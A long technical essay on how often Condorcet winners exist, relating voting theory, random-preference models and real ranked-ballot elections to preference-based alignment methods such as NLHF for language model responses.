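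When there is no Condorcet winner, a single majority cycle can include almost every option. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proves that this can generally be expected when there are several issues. A series of majority votes can then lead from almost any option to almost any other, including options that hardly anyone likes.

The condition on voters' ideals has an important exception, which McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar illustrate with two voters at the same point. Suppose two more readers join the example above, both with their ideal at exactly (1, 2). They always vote for that response. So does at least one of readers 1 and 3, because (1, 2) is on the line between their ideals and no other response is closer to both. The response therefore gets at least three of the five votes against any alternative, which makes it the Condorcet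 winner. A response that many people consider exactly right can win this way without any symmetry among the other readers' ideals.

These theorems also assume that every point in the space is an option. A short list of options may have a Condorcet winner even when the whole space has none, as there was when (1, 2) faced only A, B and C. But a language model can write a great many intermediate responses, and the case against Condorcet winners begins with how many there are.

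### Groups with different scores

The shared scale has a similar weakness, because a population can contain several groups that each have a scale of their own. Suppose three equal groups each follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The first gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 2, 1 and 0. The second gives 2 to $b$, 1 to $c$ and 0 to $a$, and the third gives 2 to $c$, 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. In the first and third groups 73% prefer $a$ to $b$, while in the second only 12% do. Over the whole population,

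$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{0.731 + 0.119 + 0.731}{3} \approx 0.527.$$

By symmetry, 52.7% also prefer $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. Every group has its own Condorcet winner, but the population has none.

The majorities in this cycle are much smaller than the 66.7% they reach when every member of a group gives the same ranking. A small improvement to one response can also break the cycle. Suppose response $a$ contains one more useful fact, which adds 0.2 to its score in all three groups. A response with that advantage would win only 55% of comparisons with an otherwise equal response, but the advantage is enough for 50.7% of the population to prefer $a$ to $c$. Since $a$ already beat $b$, it is now the Condorcet winner. Groups with different tastes therefore produce a cycle only when no response is much better than the others by everyone's standards.

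### How close is close enough?

No large population satisfies the exact conditions. Value restriction, which the economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1966, is a weaker requirement than any of those for lines and blocks. But it still fails if, for any three options, one voter ranks them $a$–$b$–$c$, another $b$–$c$–$a$ and a third $c$–$a$–$b$. Three such voters are easy to find among a few thousand people. Defenders of the view reply that a few unusual voters rarely change the outcome.

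Foley and Maskin illustrate this with Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. From left to right, the candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola, the moderate Republican Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, a Republican closer to Donald Trump. Only 4.5% of ballots ranked Begich last, which doesn't fit this left-to-right order because he is in the middle. He had the fewest first choices, 28%, but was the Condorcet winner. Against Peltola, 46% of voters preferred him, 43% preferred her, and the rest expressed no preference between them.

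The larger a Condorcet winner's majorities, the more exceptions to single-peaked preferences it can withstand. Suppose 95% of voters have single-peaked preferences, and among them the median option beats every rival by at least 6 percentage points. If the other 5% all vote against it, it still leads each rival by at least 0.95 × 6 − 5 = 0.7 points. If its margin over a rival among the 95% were only 5 points, it could lose to that rival.

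Alaska is an easy case, however, because with three candidates a voter can depart from the axis only by ranking the middle one last. With ten options, almost every possible ranking departs from it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* cites a 2013 study by Sui and colleagues in which 47% to 65% of voters in real election data fitted a pair of axes, even though two axes are a far looser requirement than one. Two axes place no restriction on preferences over four or fewer options, and three place none on preferences over up to 16. Showing that preferences have only two or three dimensions therefore does not establish that there is a Condorcet winner.

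Another reply is that majority voting still leads to outcomes near the centre, even if there is no exact Condorcet winner when a vote covers several issues. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, argue this using the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with at most half of the voters on either side. They find that plausible sequences of votes will probably end in the central area, even though McKelvey's theorem allows them to end elsewhere in principle. Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*, also use the yolk to answer these pessimistic results.

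The example with three readers supports them. If all six responses are on the list, the three compromises each beat A, B and C, so the maximal lottery gives each compromise a probability of one third and gives A, B and C zero. The compromises are within about 0.7 of each other on scales of 0 to 4, so a user might hardly notice which one she got. But this is weaker than the original claim, since the equilibrium still randomizes.

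Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no alternative can win a 64% majority against the mean voter's favourite option, however many issues there are. Under these conditions, an NLHF policy that always gave the mean voter's favourite response would never lose by that much, but it could still lose by 60% to 40%, so it need not be close to the equilibrium.

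The main reason to doubt that the election evidence carries over to language models is that parties sort both candidates and voters along a single axis, and nothing similar sorts the possible answers to a request for a birthday poem. Foley and Maskin say they are most confident where partisanship is strong, and they leave open whether preferences would still line up from left to right if states adopted Condorcet voting.

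### Where winners should be common

If Condorcet winners arise from these mechanisms, how often they exist should vary with the prompt. They should be common for debugging, arithmetic and factual questions, at least when some of the responses are wrong or incomplete. They should also be common when the responses differ mainly in one respect, such as length or reading level. They should be less common for poems, jokes, gift ideas or travel plans, because people's preferences about these can differ in many respects at once.

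Strong disagreement should not by itself make a Condorcet winner much less likely. A question about tax policy may divide annotators bitterly and still have a winner if the answers range from left to right and annotators prefer those closer to their own position. There may be no winner when annotators are asked to name a cat, even though they disagree more mildly.

The set of responses should matter as well. When responses come from models of very different ability, annotators will usually agree on which are better, and this agreement prevents many cycles. Several responses from one strong model may be almost equally good, so that the choice between them is a matter of taste. The view therefore predicts that Condorcet winners are more common when the responses come from models of very different ability than when they all come from one strong model, even with the same prompts and annotators.

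## The case that a Condorcet winner is rare among model responses

A language model can answer a single prompt in far more ways than an election has candidates. Maura-Rivero and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own proposal. If every text up to some maximum length is an option, one text seems unlikely to beat all the others, so "a strict Condorcet winner might be rare". They therefore put more weight on the top cycle, which always exists, and consider any response in it adequate.

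Liu and colleagues prove theorems that support the same intuition. If annotators rank responses at random in certain ways, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists tends to zero as the number of responses grows, so the probability that the unregularized NLHF equilibrium mixes several responses tends to one. They welcome this mixing because a model that always gives the same response suppresses the preferences of everyone who wanted a different one.

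In this setting, though, the top cycle probably contains every response once the list is long, so a guarantee that the model stays inside it would exclude nothing. The guarantee is useful only if preferences have enough structure to keep most responses out of the top cycle, and that kind of structure tends to make Condorcet winners more common too.

### Rankings drawn at random

Under impartial culture, three voters and three options give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle requires the voters to hold three different rotations of the same order, which happens in 12 profiles, so there is a Condorcet winner in the other 204, or about 94%. With many voters, the figure is about 91%. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects such probabilities from earlier work:

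| Options | 3 voters | 7 voters | Many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 92.5% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 74.9% |
| 6 | 79.8% | 72.9% | 68.5% |
| 7 | 76.1% | 68.2% | 63.1% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 64.1% | 58.5% |
| 10 | – | – | 51.1% |

The figure for three options is above 75%. It would be exactly 75% if the eight possible outcomes of the three majority comparisons were equally likely, since two of them are cycles. Harrison-Trainor explains that it is higher because each voter's ranking is consistent, so an option that beats one rival is more likely to beat the other.

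We can work out how much more likely. A random voter ranks option $a$ first or last with probability 2/3, and then $a$ is on the same side of both rivals. With probability 1/3 she ranks it in the middle, with one rival on each side. The correlation between $a$'s two margins is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. With many voters the margins are approximately normal, and two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $\rho$ are both positive with probability

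$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

For $\rho = 1/3$, each of the three options has a 30.4% chance of beating both others. At most one can do so, which makes the chance of a Condorcet winner three times that, or 91.2%.

Liu and colleagues instead draw the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and get a cycle about 6% of the time. Even random preferences seldom produce a cycle among three responses, so the argument that Condorcet winners are rare depends on having many responses to compare.

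The normal approximation works for those too. An option's margins all share one component, which reflects how highly the voters happened to place it overall. If this component has the value $y$, the option wins each of its comparisons independently with probability $\Phi(y)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Averaging over $y$, which has variance 1/2, and adding up over all $n$ options gives

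$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(y)^{\,n-1}\,\frac{e^{-y^2}}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,dy.$$

The probability of a winner is then about 32% for 20 options, 16% for 50, 9% for 100 and 1.1% for 1,000.

Pittel (2025) derives this expression in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*. The paper also proves that, under impartial culture, the probability of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero as the numbers of voters and options both grow, provided the number of voters grows faster than the fourth power of the number of options.

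### A fixed panel and a growing list

In 1968, Garman and Kamien calculated the probability that a Condorcet winner exists for small numbers of voters and options. They conjectured that for any fixed number of voters above two, this probability tends to zero as options are added. Robert May proved this in 1971, with an upper bound of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ options. For three voters he also found the leading term, about $2.78/\sqrt{n}$, which is 8.8% for 1,000 options and 2.8% for 10,000.

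For five or more voters, nobody knew how fast the probability falls until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, settled the question after about fifty years. For a fixed odd number $m$ of voters, the probability is close to

$$C_m\, n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where $C_m$ is a constant that depends only on $m$, and $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is $m/2$ rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three voters, −2/3 for five and −3/4 for seven, and approaches −1 as the panel grows.

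A rough argument for three annotators shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose each one ranks response $y$ within the top fraction $x$ of her list. A given rival is above $y$ on any one list with probability at most $x$, and on at least two of the three lists with probability at most about $3x^2$. There are about $n$ rivals, so $y$ has a reasonable chance of losing to none of them only if $x$ is around $1/\sqrt{n}$ or smaller. With 10,000 responses, $y$ would have to be in roughly the top hundred for every annotator. The chance of ranking that high is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for each annotator, or $n^{-3/2}$ for all three. Any of the $n$ responses could be the Condorcet winner, so the probability that there is one is about $n \times n^{-3/2} = n^{-1/2}$.

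Sauermann shows that a Condorcet winner can be much less likely than under impartial culture, which Brandl, Brandt and Stricker treat as the worst case when they take their simulations as an upper bound on how much real voters would make a maximal lottery randomize. In her example, the options are arranged in a circle, and each voter ranks them in order from a randomly chosen starting point. With three voters and $n$ options, a Condorcet winner then exists with probability $(3n-2)/n^2$, which is 0.3% for 1,000 options. She proves that no other distribution of rankings gives three voters a lower probability. Such preferences are unusual, but they could arise if people were choosing the hour for a daily reminder, and each wanted it at a certain hour or as soon as possible after it.

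### Responses of unequal quality

Under impartial culture, an annotator is as likely to prefer a careless answer as a careful one. Liu and colleagues relax this assumption with the Luce model, which gives each response $i$ a positive weight $\lambda_i$. An annotator ranks the responses from the top down, picking each one from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. Equal weights make every ranking equally likely, as under impartial culture. If three responses have weights 3, 1 and 1, the first is ranked top with probability 3/5.

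Their theorem requires all the weights to lie between two fixed bounds, $A$ and $B$, however long the list becomes. With bounds of 1 and 1.5, for example, an annotator never prefers one response to another with probability above 60%. Under this condition, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a winner falls at Sauermann's rate, up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed panel of three or more annotators, whether the number is odd or even. A matching lower bound shows that the exponent can't be improved. The probability still tends to zero if some annotators rank the responses however they like, as long as the rest are a large enough majority. A panel of five can include one such annotator.

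The proof of the upper bound relies on finding a rival that at least half the panel ranks above a given response $y$. Each of the $m$ annotators has a set of responses she prefers to $y$. If $\lceil m/2\rceil$ of these sets have a response in common, $y$ is not the Condorcet winner.

If two annotators each prefer a large set of responses to $y$, the sets almost always overlap. Suppose there are 10,000 responses and two of three annotators each rank 1,000 of them above $y$. If the sets were unrelated, we would expect 1,000 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 100 responses to be in both, so the sets are practically certain to share at least one. Unequal weights increase the overlap, because the same strong responses tend to be in both sets.

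Response $y$ can therefore win only if most annotators place it very near the top. This is unlikely because there are many rivals, and the bounds on the weights give $y$ at most $B/A$ times the weight of any one of them. Liu and colleagues show that each response wins with probability at most about $n^{-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Summing this bound over all responses gives the theorem.

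They also simulate panels of three to six annotators with 100 to 400 responses, running a million trials for each setting. One response has up to 1.65 times the weight of the others, so an annotator prefers it to any given rival up to 62% of the time. The probability that it is the Condorcet winner still falls at the predicted rate.

The theorem's explicit bound, however, is uninformative for lists of any realistic length. Even with three annotators and equal weights, it drops below 100% only with more than about $10^{30}$ responses. Sauermann's result shows that winners become rare with far fewer responses when the weights are equal, and the simulations suggest the same for slightly unequal weights and tiny panels. The bound gets much worse for larger panels because it contains the factor $(2B/A)^{2m}$. With 500 annotators and weights between 1 and 1.5, this factor is $3^{1000}$, about $10^{477}$.

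Lists of real responses also contain far greater differences in quality than 1 to 1.5. If annotators prefer a good answer to a string of nonsense 999 times in 1,000, the good answer has 999 times the weight. Defenders of the view can reply that nonsense doesn't affect the argument, because a good response that beats the entire list must also beat all the other good responses. If a prompt has a great many good responses with similar weights, the theorem can be applied to just those responses. The argument therefore depends on how many responses are close to the best.

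### More annotators instead of more responses

The theorem fixes the panel and lets the list grow. If we fix the list and let the panel grow, the conclusion reverses.

In the Luce model, an annotator prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. Suppose one response has a higher weight than any other. As the panel grows, the share of annotators who prefer it to each rival approaches a number above one half. The probability that it beats every rival, and so is the Condorcet winner, therefore tends to one.

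In *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) describe the same behaviour in the Mallows model, where a ranking's probability falls exponentially with the number of swaps of adjacent candidates separating it from a reference ranking. As the electorate grows, the probability that the candidate at the top of the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner tends to one. They call this limit trivial and are interested only in how fast the probability approaches it.

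Liu and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry preferences always have a Condorcet winner if there are no ties. They also prove that the Luce model almost never produces one, although it gives the same pairwise probabilities. The results are compatible because the first concerns shares of a population and the second concerns majorities within a small panel. With few annotators and many responses, some other response will nearly always win a majority by chance over the one the population prefers.

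Impartial culture is the exception to the reversal. Every share approaches one half as the panel grows, so a larger panel doesn't reveal a favourite, and the probability of a Condorcet winner settles at 91% for three options and 1.1% for 1,000.

How large does the panel have to be? Suppose that 60% of the population prefers response $y$ to each of 1,000 rivals, and that we draw $m$ annotators at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, the probability that $y$ fails to get a majority against a particular rival is at most

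$$e^{-2m(0.6-0.5)^2} = e^{-0.02m}.$$

The probability that $y$ fails against at least one of the 1,000 rivals is at most 1,000 times as large. This step holds even if the results against different rivals are related, as they would be among similar texts. To keep the total below 5% we need

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(1{,}000/0.05)}{0.02} \approx 495.$$

About 500 annotators are therefore enough for $y$ to be the winner in the sample with at least 95% probability. An exact binomial calculation shows that fewer than 400 are enough.

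The same bound gives the following panel sizes for other cases:

| Share who prefer the best response to each rival | Annotators for 1,000 rivals | Annotators for 1,000,000 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 840 |
| 55% | 2,000 | 3,400 |
| 51% | 50,000 | 84,000 |
| 50.1% | 5 million | 8.4 million |

The number of annotators required grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals, so a list a thousand times as long requires less than twice as many. The size of the lead matters far more, since reducing it from 10 percentage points above one half to 1 point makes the required number 100 times as large.

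The calculation assumes that the lead stays the same as the list grows, which is often doubtful. Suppose Bradley–Terry scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 11 responses, the best scores 0.1 higher than the runner-up, and 52.5% of people prefer it. A panel of about 1,100 people would reproduce that majority with 95% probability. With 1,001 responses, the gap is 0.001, only 50.025% prefer the best to the runner-up, and the panel would need about 11 million people to reproduce that majority with the same probability. The best response still beats the worst by 73% to 27%, but many other responses now score almost as high as the best.

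Whether the gap between the best and second-best response shrinks as we add responses depends on how quality is distributed near the top. If quality has a ceiling, as it may for answers to a factual question, more responses score just below it and the gap shrinks. But if scores follow an exponential distribution, in which each additional point makes a score rarer by the same factor, the expected gap doesn't shrink. The weights would then have no fixed upper bound, so the theorem for bounded weights wouldn't apply.

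Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of annotators and responses both increase. If scores are evenly spread, a winner becomes almost certain when the number of annotators grows faster than the square of the number of responses. If the responses don't differ in quality, Pittel's theorem shows that even growth faster than the fourth power isn't enough. So in general, the numbers of annotators and responses alone don't determine whether a winner becomes almost certain.

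These calculations assume that annotators rank independently, which Caizergues and colleagues point out is less restrictive than it sounds. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, we can in principle treat interchangeable voters as independent once we fix some hidden factor that influences them all. If that factor were the year's fashion, for example, the favourite response might change from year to year, but a large panel would still find the favourite for its year.

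### Which majority the preference model estimates

Liu and colleagues justify their choice of limit by noting that a real project has finitely many annotators, while the possible responses can be infinite. This is true of the data, but developers collect the data to estimate the preferences of a population. Both *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* and Maura-Rivero and colleagues define the preference model in NLHF as giving the share of a population that prefers one response to another, and neither definition includes the number of annotators. With few labels, the estimated majorities may be wrong, but more data would correct them.

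If the preference model were accurate and people followed the Luce model with one highest weight, the equilibrium for each prompt would be a single response. Liu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same model. Under impartial culture, every pair of responses would tie in the population. Every policy would then be an equilibrium, including those that always give the same response. The theorem that links mixed equilibria to the absence of a Condorcet winner wouldn't apply, because it assumes no ties.

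One could object that society is also finite. If each of eight billion people has a fixed ranking of all possible texts, then society is a panel too, and there are far more texts than people. If scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, a panel of eight billion would have at least a 95% chance of correctly comparing the best response with the runner-up only if there were no more than about 27,000 responses. Many prompts surely have more good responses than that.

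This objection is correct but matters little in practice. In a panel of that size, chance moves a majority margin by about a thousandth of a percentage point. If another response did beat the highest-scoring one by chance, the margin would be about this size, too small for any preference model to detect. A policy that always gave the highest-scoring response would therefore serve any developer's purpose as well as the true equilibrium.

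The theorems about random panels therefore provide little support for the claim that NLHF would mix responses. Cycles in the population shares themselves would support it better, and these can happen when people weigh several issues differently or belong to groups with different tastes. The Luce model leaves out these differences because it gives each response one weight that applies to everybody. To support their conclusion about NLHF, Liu and colleagues would need a model in which the weights vary from person to person, and a proof that Condorcet winners remain rare as the number of people grows.

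There is also some evidence that a trained preference model's estimates are far from random. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, at least 73.8% of the 64-response samples had a Condorcet winner, compared with about 13% under the impartial-culture formula for 64 options and many voters. The 73.8% comes from one preference model's estimates, not human votes, and a model that understates real disagreements would produce too many winners. But the model would have to be wrong very often for the true figure to be close to 13%.

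### Counting near-copies

Both impartial culture and the Luce model give every response its own independent place in each annotator's ranking, which is implausible for two summaries that differ by a comma. Most annotators would rank those summaries side by side or refuse to choose between them, but in a random ranking of 1,000 responses, any two given responses are adjacent with a probability of only 0.2%.

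Sauermann makes a similar point about a group of friends choosing a holiday rental. Someone who likes the beach will rank many beach rentals highly, and someone who likes hiking will do the same for mountain rentals. She adds that some rentals are probably better than others by anyone's standards, which is why friends usually find one that suits them despite the long list.

The Luce model handles copies badly even when there are few responses. Suppose two different answers have equal weights, so each comes first for half the annotators. If we add a reworded copy of the second answer with the same weight, the share who rank the first answer top drops to one third in the model. Real annotators who liked the first answer would have no reason to change their minds, so the share would stay at about one half.

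To see how much copies matter, suppose that 1,000 responses consist of 10 different answers with 100 phrasings each. Every annotator ranks the answers in random order, keeping the phrasings of each answer together but in random order. With many annotators, one answer beats the other nine with probability 51%, and one of its phrasings beats the other 99 with probability 9%, so a single response beats all the others about 4.5% of the time. This is four times the figure for 1,000 unrelated responses, but still low.

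The 51% matters more to a user, however, because whenever one answer beats the other nine, the maximal lottery gives that answer all the probability and randomizes only over how to phrase it. The top cycle then also contains only phrasings of that answer, usually all 100 of them. So although Maura-Rivero and colleagues are right that the exact winning text may be rare, their preference for the top cycle makes more sense here than it did for unrelated responses.

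The probability of a Condorcet winner also falls more slowly as options are added if the responses are similar, even when they aren't close copies. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters judge options by their positions in a space, a common assumption in political science. The probability falls from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. Under impartial culture with many voters, it falls from 91% to about 16% over the same range.

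How much this helps depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, every good response gives the same answer, so a list of 1,000 responses may contain only one or two different answers. If it asks for a cat's name, 1,000 different names are 1,000 separate options, and grouping similar responses would hardly shorten the list. People's tastes in names also differ, and few names are better than the rest by everyone's standards.

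## Elections and voter surveys

Political elections are the best way to test these arguments on real preferences, because some governments publish the full rankings that voters submit. About 99% of the elections in recent collections of these ballots have a Condorcet winner. Large voter surveys give similar results, but older studies found noticeably more cases without one.

### Counts from published ballots

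Most ranked-choice elections in the United States use instant runoff. Officials count first choices, eliminate the candidate with the fewest, transfer that candidate's ballots to each voter's next remaining choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. This method can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, as it did in Alaska in August 2022, but researchers can still use the published ballots to compare every pair of candidates.

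Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, did this for 1,936 elections in three countries while testing a new voting rule:

| | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| **Scotland** | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| **Australia** | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |

The US elections include 28 for officers of the American Psychological Association, and the other 510 were for local, state or federal office. The Scottish elections were for local councils, and the Australian ones were for mayors and state legislatures.

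Under impartial culture, 8.8% of elections with three candidates and many voters have no Condorcet winner. At that rate, about 170 of the 1,936 elections would lack one, but only 16 did. Some of the 16 may not be cycles. In two of the Scottish cases, Todd and Volić report a tie under minimax, a rule that picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Most likely, the top two candidates tied with each other and lost to nobody, which would make each a weak Condorcet winner.

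Scotland accounts for 14 of the 16 cases. Its wards usually elect several councillors, so a party often has several candidates on the ballot. *Studying RCV methods with real election data* points out that the party's supporters may rank them differently. Scottish elections also have more candidates and far fewer voters, which makes close results more likely. Parties with several candidates can't explain every case, though. In Aberdeenshire's West Garioch ward in 2022, three of the eight candidates formed a cycle at the top, even though no two of the eight were from the same party.

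The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's larger 2024–25 study covered about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections. About 2,000 were political elections from the same three countries, so they probably overlap heavily with Todd and Volić's data. *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (McCormick, 2025) reports that the institute also simulated more than 60 million elections. The institute found that instant runoff and Condorcet methods chose the same candidate in an overwhelming majority of the real elections.

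This agreement is only indirect evidence that Condorcet winners are common, because Condorcet methods elect someone even when there is no Condorcet winner. In both US elections without one, the three standard Condorcet methods that Todd and Volić tested all elected the instant-runoff winner.

### An election without a winner

One of those two elections was for school director in District 4 of Oakland, California, in November 2022. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, analyses the individual ballots. With write-in candidates left out, Nick Resnick had 10,015 first choices, Mike Hutchinson had 8,227 and Pecolia Manigo had 8,190. Instant runoff eliminates Manigo, and Hutchinson then beats Resnick.

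The county nevertheless declared Resnick the winner. The Alameda County Registrar of Voters later explained that its tally system had failed to move a ballot on to the next choice when the first was blank. McCune found that the error also affected ballots with a write-in candidate first, and that 235 ballots in total were missing from the first round. Without them, Hutchinson came last instead of Manigo, so the system eliminated the wrong candidate. Resnick took office and then resigned, and Hutchinson replaced him in March 2023.

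Even with every ballot counted correctly, there is no Condorcet winner:

| Comparison | For the first | For the second | No preference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hutchinson against Resnick** | 12,421 | 12,165 | 1,846 | 256 |
| **Resnick against Manigo** | 12,352 | 11,753 | 2,327 | 599 |
| **Manigo against Hutchinson** | 11,370 | 11,322 | 3,740 | 48 |

The margins add up to 903 votes, so the formula for three-option cycles gives

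$$p_{\text{Hutchinson}} = \frac{599}{903} \approx 66.3\%,\qquad p_{\text{Manigo}} = \frac{256}{903} \approx 28.3\%,\qquad p_{\text{Resnick}} = \frac{48}{903} \approx 5.3\%.$$

Resnick had the most first-choice votes but gets the smallest probability, because Manigo and Hutchinson almost tied. Manigo had the fewest first-choice votes but gets a probability of more than a quarter.

This electorate could have had a Condorcet winner if about one voter in a thousand had voted differently. If 25 of the 2,246 voters who ranked Resnick first, Manigo second and Hutchinson third had swapped their last two choices, Hutchinson would have beaten Manigo by two votes, and his probability would have risen from 66% to 100%. Even on the actual ballots, a rule that always chose Hutchinson would lose to its strongest rival by less than 0.2 percentage points.

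Todd and Volić find the same cycle with slightly different margins: 299, 557 and 46. They may have processed irregular ballots differently, since several hundred voters skipped a rank or gave two candidates the same rank. With their margins, the maximal lottery gives Hutchinson a 62% chance, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%.

McCune knew of only one earlier US ranked-choice election without a Condorcet winner, the 2021 city council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. That race had five candidates, but voters could rank only three, so he thinks the cycle might have disappeared if they could have ranked all five. Oakland's ballots had room for a complete ranking, although many voters didn't give one.

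### Incomplete rankings

About 30% of the Oakland ballots name only one of the three candidates. Such ballots are common elsewhere too. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, looked at 182 elections and found that ballots often run out of listed candidates before the count ends, leaving the winner without a majority of all the ballots cast.

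Incomplete rankings can make Condorcet winners look more common than they are. If every voter named only a favourite, the candidate with the most first choices would be the Condorcet winner, barring a tie for first place. Ballots that are only partly incomplete can also hide a cycle. Suppose 40 voters rank three candidates $a$–$b$–$c$, 35 rank them $b$–$c$–$a$ and 25 rank them $c$–$a$–$b$. With full rankings, $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $c$ beats $a$ by 60 to 40. But if 60% of each group name only their favourite, $a$ beats $c$ by 40 to 39 and $b$ by 50 to 35, so $a$ appears to be the Condorcet winner.

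The Oakland cycle remains if we assume that voters who named only one candidate would have split between the other two in the same proportions as voters with the same first choice who did name a second. Hutchinson's lead over Resnick grows from 256 votes to about 851, because Manigo's supporters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick by almost two to one. Resnick's lead over Manigo shrinks from 599 to about 115, and Manigo's lead over Hutchinson grows from 48 to about 99.

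The cycle remains, but the lottery changes greatly, to 80% for Manigo, 11% for Hutchinson and 9% for Resnick. The real preferences of voters who ranked fewer candidates could differ from those of voters who ranked more.

Incomplete ballots could plausibly hide some cycles in other elections, but it is hard to tell how many. They would have to hide about 150 in Todd and Volić's 1,936 elections for the true share with a Condorcet winner to be as low as impartial culture predicts for three candidates, which seems unlikely.

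### Who reaches the ballot

In many elections, one candidate is the first choice of more than half the voters and is therefore the Condorcet winner, however voters rank the others. According to McCune, the 182 elections in his study with Graham-Squire all went to at least a second round, so no candidate started with a majority. Dividing the two known US cases without a Condorcet winner by these 182 elections instead of all 538 raises the rate from 0.4% to 1.1%. This comparison is rough because the two collections differ, but the rate is still well below 8.8%.

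The average number of candidates also overstates how many serious options voters had. In Minneapolis, where about 10,000 people voted, Todd and Volić's margins show that two of the five candidates each lost to all three leaders by more than 2,000 votes. The three leaders formed the top cycle, so removing the two weak candidates would not have changed the maximal lottery. A Condorcet winner is more likely when there are only a few serious candidates, but that can't explain rates of 99%, which are higher than impartial culture predicts even for three candidates.

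Parties probably matter more. A party that nominates one person for an office keeps that person's closest rivals off the ballot, the candidates voters would find hardest to separate on a left-right axis. Cycles may be more common where parties don't do this. The Oakland race was nonpartisan. In Minneapolis, the top cycle contained a Democrat, a Green and a Democratic Socialist, while the only Republican lost to every other candidate.

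*Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) describes a similar example from within one party. A poll from the spring of 2015 asked about head-to-head contests between Jeb Bush, Chris Christie, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker, all possible candidates for the Republican presidential nomination. Three of the four formed a cycle at the top. This poll and the two elections fit Foley and Maskin's view that a Condorcet winner is most likely when partisanship is strong, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

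### Survey ratings from 59 countries

Surveys partly avoid the problem of incomplete ballots because interviewers ask about each party or candidate separately. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a set of national post-election surveys. The data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021, with 424,413 respondents. Each respondent rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like.

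Barbaro and Kurella turn each person's ratings of parties or candidates into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing unrated options at the bottom. They then compare every pair of options over the whole national sample, ignoring electoral districts. Among the parliamentary and presidential elections they study, only Peru's 2011 presidential election has a majority cycle that rules out a Condorcet winner.

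Barbaro and Kurella tested whether sampling error could have affected these results by drawing 10,000 new samples for each election from its own respondents, with replacement. For the Peruvian presidential election, 73.9% of these samples had no cycle. Some of the surveys come with weights that correct for under-represented groups of voters. When they applied the weights to Peru, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. They therefore conclude that there is no robust evidence of a cycle in any of the 253 elections.

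In their January 2025 working paper of the same title, Barbaro and Kurella found no cycles "with only one exception", Peru. They already doubted this exception because about 70% of the new samples had no cycle. The stronger conclusion in the published version relies on the weights. But the published version also reports 14 parliamentary elections with a cycle in at least one of the new samples, compared with two in the working paper. In most of the 14, fewer than 1% of samples have a cycle.

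Narrow majorities rarely produced cycles. In the 2017 Dutch election, the closest contest Barbaro and Kurella discuss, the centre-left party D66 won only 12% of the vote but was the Condorcet winner. Respondents preferred D66 to the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD to the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle only if D66 stayed ahead of GroenLinks. But a sample with GroenLinks ahead of the VVD and the VVD ahead of D66 would usually have GroenLinks ahead of D66 too, so GroenLinks would beat both and there would be no cycle. Such a sample is also unlikely, because only about 5% of respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third among the three parties.

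### What ratings can conceal

When rankings are based on ratings, an 11-point scale can't record a slight preference between two parties that a person gives the same score, and these ties make cycles less likely. To test the effect, Barbaro and Kurella added random noise of up to 1.1 points in either direction to every rating, which breaks nearly all the ties. They repeated this 10,000 times for each election, and only four elections had cycles in more than 5% of the repetitions. They also replaced missing ratings with the party's median rating instead of placing the party last. This changed the Condorcet winner in some elections, but cycles remained just as rare.

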